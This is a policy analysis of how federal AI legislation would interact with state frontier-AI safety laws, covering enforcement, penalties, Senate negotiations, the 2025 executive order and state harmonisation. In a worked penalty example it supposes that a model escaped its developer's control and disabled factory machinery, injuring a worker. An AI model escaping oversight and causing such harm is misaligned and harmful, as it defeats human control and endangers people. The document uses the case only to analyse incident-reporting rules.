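States were slow to enforce COPPA and have done so only occasionally, though sometimes against the biggest companies. The FTC's rule took effect in April 2000, and the first state suits came from Texas in December 2007, when the FTC had already brought about a dozen cases. New Jersey and New York followed with cases against app makers and children's websites. Later cases were larger. In 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million in a joint federal and New York case, with $136 million going to the federal government and $34 million to New York. In October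 2023, 33 states sued Meta together under COPPA and their own consumer laws.

Dodd-Frank claims are more common, though they make up a small part of states' consumer work, and states usually bring them alongside state-law claims. The federal claim can fill gaps in state law. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithmic UDAP* that seven states exempt most lenders from their consumer statutes. Dodd-Frank also bans "abusive" practices, which few state laws mention, such as taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's confusion.

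The lawsuits against the student loan company Navient show what difference a stay can make. The bureau sued in January 2017, and Pennsylvania filed its own suit that October, partly under Dodd-Frank. Navient argued that the bureau's case blocked Pennsylvania's federal claims, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that Dodd-Frank lets both cases proceed. Navient settled with 39 attorneys general in January 2022 for $1.85 billion, mostly in canceled loans. It settled with the bureau for $120 million in September 2024, more than two and a half years later. The amounts aren't directly comparable, because the states also challenged how Navient had made some of its loans.

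Under the July bill's rule, Pennsylvania could not have brought its federal claims while the bureau's case was pending, but it could still have sued under its state consumer law. A state enforcing AI incident reporting might have only federal claims if courts decide that the July bill displaces state reporting duties.

Enforcement power also can't protect a state from changes to the federal rules. Gillis and colleagues describe how the consumer bureau announced in 2022 that it would treat discriminatory lending as an unfair practice, a court vacated that policy in 2023, and the bureau abandoned its appeal in 2025. If a future Under Secretary cut the minimum requirements for safety plans to a page, the states could enforce only the requirements that remained.

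### A report ten days late

Suppose Congress has passed the July bill. At 9 a.m. on Monday, May 1, 2028, a developer learns that one of its models escaped control over the weekend and disabled machinery at a factory, injuring a worker. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour rule for urgent incidents doesn't apply. The report is due after 72 hours, at 9 a.m. on May 4, and the company files it at 9 a.m. on May 14. The maximum federal penalty is:

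10 days × $1 million = $10 million

The company must also report the incident under all three state laws, because a loss of control injured someone. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives the company 15 days from discovery to report, so the report is on time there. If the company had used SB 53's option to follow a federal reporting rule instead, the report would be late in California too.

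New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both set a 72-hour reporting deadline. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, $3 million for later ones. The forum also says that the state laws, unlike GAAIA, don't clearly cap the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. If a report were ten days late, a state might therefore argue that each day was a new violation and seek $28 million, with $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other nine. The company would answer that one late report is one violation.

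The table shows the most the company could owe if New York, Illinois and the federal government all acted, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | New York | Illinois | Federal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The federal act displaces the state reporting laws | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| State laws survive, and this is the company's first violation | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| State laws survive, and the company has violated each before | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
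| State laws survive, and courts count each late day as a state violation | 28 | 28 | 10 | 66 |

The stay in the July bill wouldn't prevent the larger totals, because it pauses only suits under the federal act. New York and Illinois could pursue their state claims while the Justice Department pursued the federal one.

The two states might instead both sue for the federal penalty. The bill caps the penalty "per violation", so the better reading is that the company owes at most $10 million however many states sue. But the bill has no rule for which state's case goes first or who keeps the money. A simple rule would send all the suits to the judge who received the first one and let other states join within 60 days.

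Even the full $10 million fine is small for a leading developer. It would cover little more than two hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. For a company of that size, a court order to change its practices probably matters more.

### Stalling and weak settlements

A federal administration friendly to a developer could shield it from a state lawsuit by suing it first. States must normally send their complaint to Washington before filing, so the Justice Department could file a short complaint before the state does and then do little with it. The Washington Examiner described a similar risk in GAAIA, which would have let the federal government step in at any time and freeze a state's case. Signs of this tactic would include a federal suit filed within days of a state's notice, followed by months without requests for documents or testimony.

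Congress could make each stay, and each ban on new state suits, expire after 180 days unless the Justice Department showed the judge that it was making real progress. The state should also be able to ask for urgent orders during that time, such as one to stop the company from deleting records. Some companies would have to defend two cases at once after a stay or ban expired, but the judges could let both cases use the same documents and depositions.

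Delay can also cause a state to lose its claim. The general deadline for suing over federal penalties is five years, and the bureau's case against Navient lasted more than seven. A state that sued before the federal government would preserve its claim, but a state barred from suing during the federal case could miss the deadline. The statute should pause the deadline for states while a federal case is pending. Otherwise, careful attorneys general would have a reason to sue before they had finished investigating.

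The Justice Department could also settle for very little. If it accepted $100,000 for the late report in the example and required no changes, the company would argue that the settlement was a binding resolution that ended the states' cases too. Dropping a case might have the same effect. In January 2025 the consumer bureau sued Capital One, alleging that it had cost savings customers more than $2 billion in interest. Six weeks later, under new leadership, the bureau dropped the case "with prejudice", meaning it could not sue again over the same claims. New York filed its own suit in May. Under the July bill, Capital One could have argued that the dismissal counted as a resolution on the merits, so any stay should remain in place.

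A federal settlement or dismissal should bind the states only if a judge approves it after hearing their objections. This review could follow antitrust law, which since 1974 has required the Justice Department to publish proposed settlements for 60 days of public comment and a judge to find that each one serves the public interest. Judges rarely reject these settlements, so an AI statute should also require the department to publish the maximum penalty and explain any large reduction from it.

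### Expertise, leaks and double penalties

Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that many state offices have larger enforcement budgets, but that doesn't mean they can hire people who understand frontier models. A state can use emails and dates to prove that a report was ten days late, but it needs specialists to prove that a company misdescribed how well its model resists theft. If states brought only cases over late reports for several years, or dropped harder cases whenever a company produced an expert, a lack of specialists would be the likely reason.

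States could share a team of enforcement specialists. Hiring ten at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or $60,000 per state if all 50 contributed. Congress could pay for the team from fees on large developers, and its members could work on any participating state's case. Attorneys general have already begun to pool their knowledge. In November 2025, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah announced a task force on consumer safeguards whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to JD Supra's *State Enforcement in the Wake of Trump Executive Order*. A shared enforcement team would have to exclude such companies because it might investigate them.

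Leaks are also a risk, and the first sign of one might be an attack on a weakness described only in an incident report. Under the July bill, a state can gain the power to sue over incident reporting only if it also opts in to receive the reports. Congress should separate the two, so that a state without secure systems could receive a list of filings and request particular reports when it needed them. State staff could read sensitive reports on a secure federal system that recorded who opened each file. An office that leaked could lose access temporarily but keep its right to sue, so that one careless employee couldn't end a state's enforcement.

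To prevent double penalties, Congress could cap the total for one violation at the highest amount any single government could have collected. In the example, a company with no earlier violations would owe at most $10 million instead of $12 million. If courts counted each late day separately under state law, it would owe at most $28 million instead of $66 million. The cap should not cover refunds, compensation or penalties for a different wrong, such as lying to customers about the incident.

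A cap could make governments race to collect first. Congress could avoid this by fixing shares in advance, perhaps with 20% for the states that worked on the case, the share New York received from the YouTube settlement. The three bills of late 2026 would need such a rule more than the July bill does, because they leave stronger state laws in force. If Congress thinks the penalties are too small for companies this large, it should raise the federal maximum, since the number of states that sue has little to do with how serious a violation was.

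## Negotiating the bargain, and what happens without one

Congress can't enact any of these terms unless enough of the interested parties accept them. Each party will compare a proposed deal with what it can get if the talks fail.

| Party | Main aim | What it can offer | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | One set of safety rules and protection from stricter ones later | Access for assessors, and fees to pay a regulator | Follow the strictest state law everywhere and fight lawsuits |
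| Smaller AI firms | Relief from differing state rules on chatbots and hiring tools | Political support in many districts | Comply state by state, or avoid some states |
| State legislators | Freedom to respond to new harms | Matching definitions, and acceptance of federal reports | Keep passing laws |
| State attorneys general | Full use of state consumer law | Restraint in seeking orders about model design | Keep suing |
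| Child-safety and consumer groups | Strong chatbot rules and the right to sue | Endorsements that Democrats value | Campaign in state capitals |
| AI safety groups | Binding federal standards and outside testing | Endorsements and technical advice | State laws, and public pressure after each incident |
| Congressional Democrats | Federal safeguards that don't weaken state ones | Votes, and control of both chambers from January | Hearings and subpoenas |
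| Congressional Republicans | A national market with light rules | Votes that most Senate bills need | Block bills and support executive action |
| White House | One "minimally burdensome" standard | The president's signature | Lawsuits, funding conditions and informal pressure |

Attorneys general probably have the best fallback, since they already have suits under way and need nothing from Congress. Frontier developers have a worse fallback. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sen. Ted Cruz in May 2025 that complying with 50 sets of rules would be very difficult, and PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* lists him among the technology leaders who welcomed a ban on state AI laws.

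Future state laws probably worry these companies more than present ones. Suppose a developer would spend $5 million over five years on duplicate state filings, and there is a 25% chance that some state will require a new safeguard costing $400 million. The expected cost of the new law is $100 million, or 20 times the cost of the paperwork. A federal floor with a shared reporting form would save the developer only the $5 million. Safety groups also have future laws in mind when they resist a ceiling, which would rule out the stronger laws they hope to win later.

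A narrow deal would change little for smaller firms. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the July FRONTIER Act would impose no duties on companies outside the frontier. It would also give them almost no relief from state rules. A start-up selling a companion chatbot in 20 states would still face 20 sets of chatbot rules, although the industry relies heavily on small companies' compliance costs to argue for preemption.

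### From GAAIA to the revised FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released GAAIA in June as a discussion draft to collect objections. They had tried to give many members of Congress a reason to support it. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft incorporated several bipartisan bills on subjects such as cybersecurity, AI education, fraud, whistleblowers and data center energy efficiency. In return, states would lose their power over model development for three years. Trahan's office told Roll Call that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized".

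House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states then signed a bipartisan letter against the preemption clause, King recounts. Because the signers came from so many states and both parties, the sponsors could hardly dismiss the objection as California defending its own law.

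Some critics, including Bullock, liked the rest of the draft, so the sponsors could gain support by narrowing preemption without weakening the duties on companies. In July they narrowed preemption from model development in general to three subjects, shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and gave the Commerce Department its emergency power over dangerous models. They also dropped the three-year limit on preemption, the $100 million a year for CAISI and the whistleblower protections, so critics of GAAIA lost some provisions they wanted.

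The narrower clause changed several minds, including that of Public Knowledge, which had objected to GAAIA and now backed the bill. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but warned that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety group, found it "meaningfully better than GAAIA". The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also praised the bill, but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI acknowledged the improvement but withheld its support, citing preemption and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

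By September the safety and consumer groups were asking for more. The coalition letter that ARI published on September 16 cites the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblower accounts. It asks for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent evaluations before a model is used internally or publicly, and a federal floor. The July bill provides none of these in full, since companies write their own safety plans and states can't add duties in its three subjects. Yet Public Knowledge and Encode, which had welcomed that bill less than two months earlier, signed the letter. It describes these demands as a minimum and warns Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

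Trahan's November revision meets the demand for a floor but not the demand for binding standards. Obernolte, who had accepted two rounds of narrower preemption, has not signed on to it. He may have decided that a bill with no ceiling offers Republicans too little. But Trahan released the revision two weeks after Democrats won the House, when she needed a Republican partner less to bring a bill to a vote, so his absence doesn't prove that she conceded too much to the states.

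### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved, tried to negotiate a different exchange. Under the terms Stan described, Republicans would accept a duty of care for AI developers and a federal power to block unsafe models, and Democrats would agree to displace state AI laws. A company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court.

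The negotiators disagreed over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Cruz said the project was about biological and nuclear threats. Cruz had already canceled a committee vote before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

In early September this looked like the most likely route to action on AI safety in 2026, but it then lost momentum. A day after reporting that senators might introduce it within a week, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's lead Democrat, had publicly raised concerns about it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the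 talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

A developer may also have held up the deal. Newsquawk, a financial headline service, relayed a report from the news outlet Punchbowl that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report is secondhand and relies on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence about who stopped the talks. It is plausible, though, because the bill would have applied to only a few companies, and senators may want those companies to support it or at least not publicly oppose it.

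The talks also left out the state officials who would lose power. An earlier deal made without them, the 2025 compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, had failed. State officials kept objecting to it, and Blackburn then joined Democrats on the amendment that removed the moratorium, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

### The White House's fallback

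After that defeat, supporters of a moratorium tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Thune conceded that this was "controversial" and said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights", according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*. The attempt failed, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025.

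An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. This one tells federal agencies to use powers they already have.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General: form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days | Formed in January; the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado |
| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days | Apparently missed its March deadline |
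| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states with such laws | 90 days | No state publicly known to have lost money |
| Federal Trade Commission: explain when its ban on deception displaces state AI laws | 90 days | Draft policy statement released for comment in July |
| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | No standard in force |

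The order also tells agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their other grants.

The task force's first major case concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing mainly that the law would violate the First Amendment by making its models express the state's views. The Justice Department joined the case with an equal protection claim, objecting that the law made companies guard against unintended disparities between groups but exempted efforts to increase diversity.

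Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before any judge had ruled on these arguments. The administration could fairly count this as a success, since the duty it opposed is gone. But Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the law in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it, so the suit may only have sped up changes that were already coming. The suit also set no precedent that the administration could use against another state.

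xAI has had less success in California, where it challenged AB 2013, the law on training-data disclosure. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. That ruling is preliminary, but it suggests that states willing to defend their laws can keep enforcing them for some time.

A challenge to SB 53 would face a similar delay and an uncertain result. The argument that California is regulating the whole country became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld the state's rules on how farmers house pigs, even though farms in other states bore almost all the costs. The First Amendment is a more serious threat. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Safety plans differ because they describe how a company controls a dangerous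 product, but a developer could argue that they also force it to take positions on a disputed subject.

If that argument succeeded, it would also endanger the July FRONTIER Act, which requires similar plans. A court might strike down the federal disclosure duty but leave the preemption clause standing, so that neither the federal government nor the states could require disclosure. The bill needs a sentence saying that it stops preempting a state duty once a court strikes down the federal counterpart.

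The funding threat puts more money at stake than most state AI laws could cost a state. About $21 billion of the $42 billion federal broadband program remained after states chose cheaper projects than Congress had expected. But Congress set the program's terms, and federal courts blocked the first Trump administration when it added immigration conditions to grants without Congress's permission. The Federal Trade Commission's statement would also have limited force, because courts don't have to accept an agency's opinion that federal law displaces a state's.

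Informal pressure has probably been more effective. In early 2026 Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, sponsored a frontier AI bill. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Such a letter carries weight with Republican legislators but would do little in California, New York or Illinois, which passed the existing frontier laws. The executive fallback therefore seems better at stopping new laws in Republican states than at removing the ones developers already follow. Its influence in Republican states may not last either, since Fiefia went on to defeat a sitting state senator and will enter the Senate.

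The administration's view of AI risk has changed since it issued the order. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Before then, officials had mostly dismissed national security concerns about AI while trying to preempt state safety laws. Now the White House task force wants frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Illinois also requires outside audits, so on this point the White House and a Democratic state mainly disagree about which government should impose the requirement.

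### The states' fallback

States can answer the complaint that their laws form a patchwork by making those laws match, and they began doing so before Congress took up the subject. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the fight over California's SB 1047, frontier bills in California, New York and Michigan relied more on transparency and less on liability. All three bills required major developers to publish safety protocols covering risk assessment, security and deployment. Michigan's bill has not become law, but New York and Illinois now have laws much like California's SB 53.

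All three laws now use the 10^26 threshold, require a published safety plan and cover the same four kinds of reportable incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they also apply a revenue test only to large developers and count a catastrophe only if the harm comes from a single incident. They differ mainly in that California allows more time to report, Illinois requires an audit, and the reports go to different offices.

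A developer can comply with all three at once by writing one safety plan, hiring one auditor, and reporting every incident within 72 hours to four offices, two of them in Illinois. None of this would require a different model for each state, so the differences between frontier safety laws only add paperwork. State laws on chatbots and hiring software differ more, but the July FRONTIER Act would leave those laws alone. The best argument for federal frontier rules remains that Washington has intelligence and technical staff that matching state laws can't supply.

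The industry can reply that the laws may not stay similar. New York's legislature first passed a noticeably different bill, and any of the three states could amend its law next year. Officials can also interpret identical words differently. California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, but New York's new office might reach the opposite conclusion about a similar attack in 2027. Copying has also spread mistakes, as none of the three laws requires a developer to report stolen weights before someone is hurt.

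The threat of federal preemption did not produce uniform state rules on data security for insurers. State insurance commissioners adopted a model law in 2017. The US Treasury urged states to enact it and recommended that Congress preempt them if they had not achieved uniform rules within five years. Fewer than half had enacted it by the deadline, and Congress did not act. Uniformity should be easier to achieve for frontier AI, because three legislatures have already passed largely uniform rules, which even a company based in Texas will follow.

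The three states could go further by adopting a shared reporting form and a common 72-hour deadline, and by agreeing to treat one another's official interpretations as persuasive. They could do this through parallel statutes and regulations. A binding compact would be more durable but might need Congress's consent. Either approach would reduce the burden on developers of having no federal law, which would weaken their case for preemption and make them less eager for a deal.

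### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control on January 3, 2027, when the current bills lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but committees will have to start over. The 11 AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer will lose that progress unless the House votes on them in December. The lapse will matter little for H.R. 9925, which never got past referral.

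The election has given Democrats the power to write the first draft and decide what reaches the floor. A broad moratorium now has almost no chance before 2029. Cantwell, who criticized the Senate talks from outside, is in line to chair the Commerce Committee. Senate Democrats are already debating how to act quickly, and one has proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A single committee could avoid some of the jurisdictional disputes that slow AI bills, though the Senate would have to authorize it to send bills to the floor.

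But Democrats can't enact a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Republicans and the president can therefore block a federal floor, just as Democrats can block a ceiling.

Delay affects the parties differently. The New York and Illinois laws start applying to developers on January 1. Once developers have built procedures around those laws, a bill that only removes duplicate paperwork will be worth less to them. Most state legislatures meet early in the year and can pass new laws while Congress is still organizing. The White House's position will weaken somewhat, because Democratic committees can demand the task force's records and try to cut its funding.

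Each party in Congress could still campaign on AI in 2028 instead of compromising. Two House members argue against waiting in essays that Hashim and colleagues published in December. Trahan writes that Democrats can't put off safeguards until 2028, while Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wants his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

A federal floor with limited relief for companies is probably the most realistic trade. Democrats would keep stronger state laws in force. Republicans could tell companies that one federal report, plan or audit would satisfy the matching state duties, and that a favorable assessment would help them in court. The White House would have to give up its demand for a single national standard, and state attorneys general would have to tolerate some federal involvement when they seek orders about model design.

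Developers might still refuse, since this trade does not protect them from the future state laws they fear most. A temporary ceiling on new state audit rules, starting only once federal assessors had begun work, could persuade them. But groups that signed the September letter would then probably withdraw their support for the bill.
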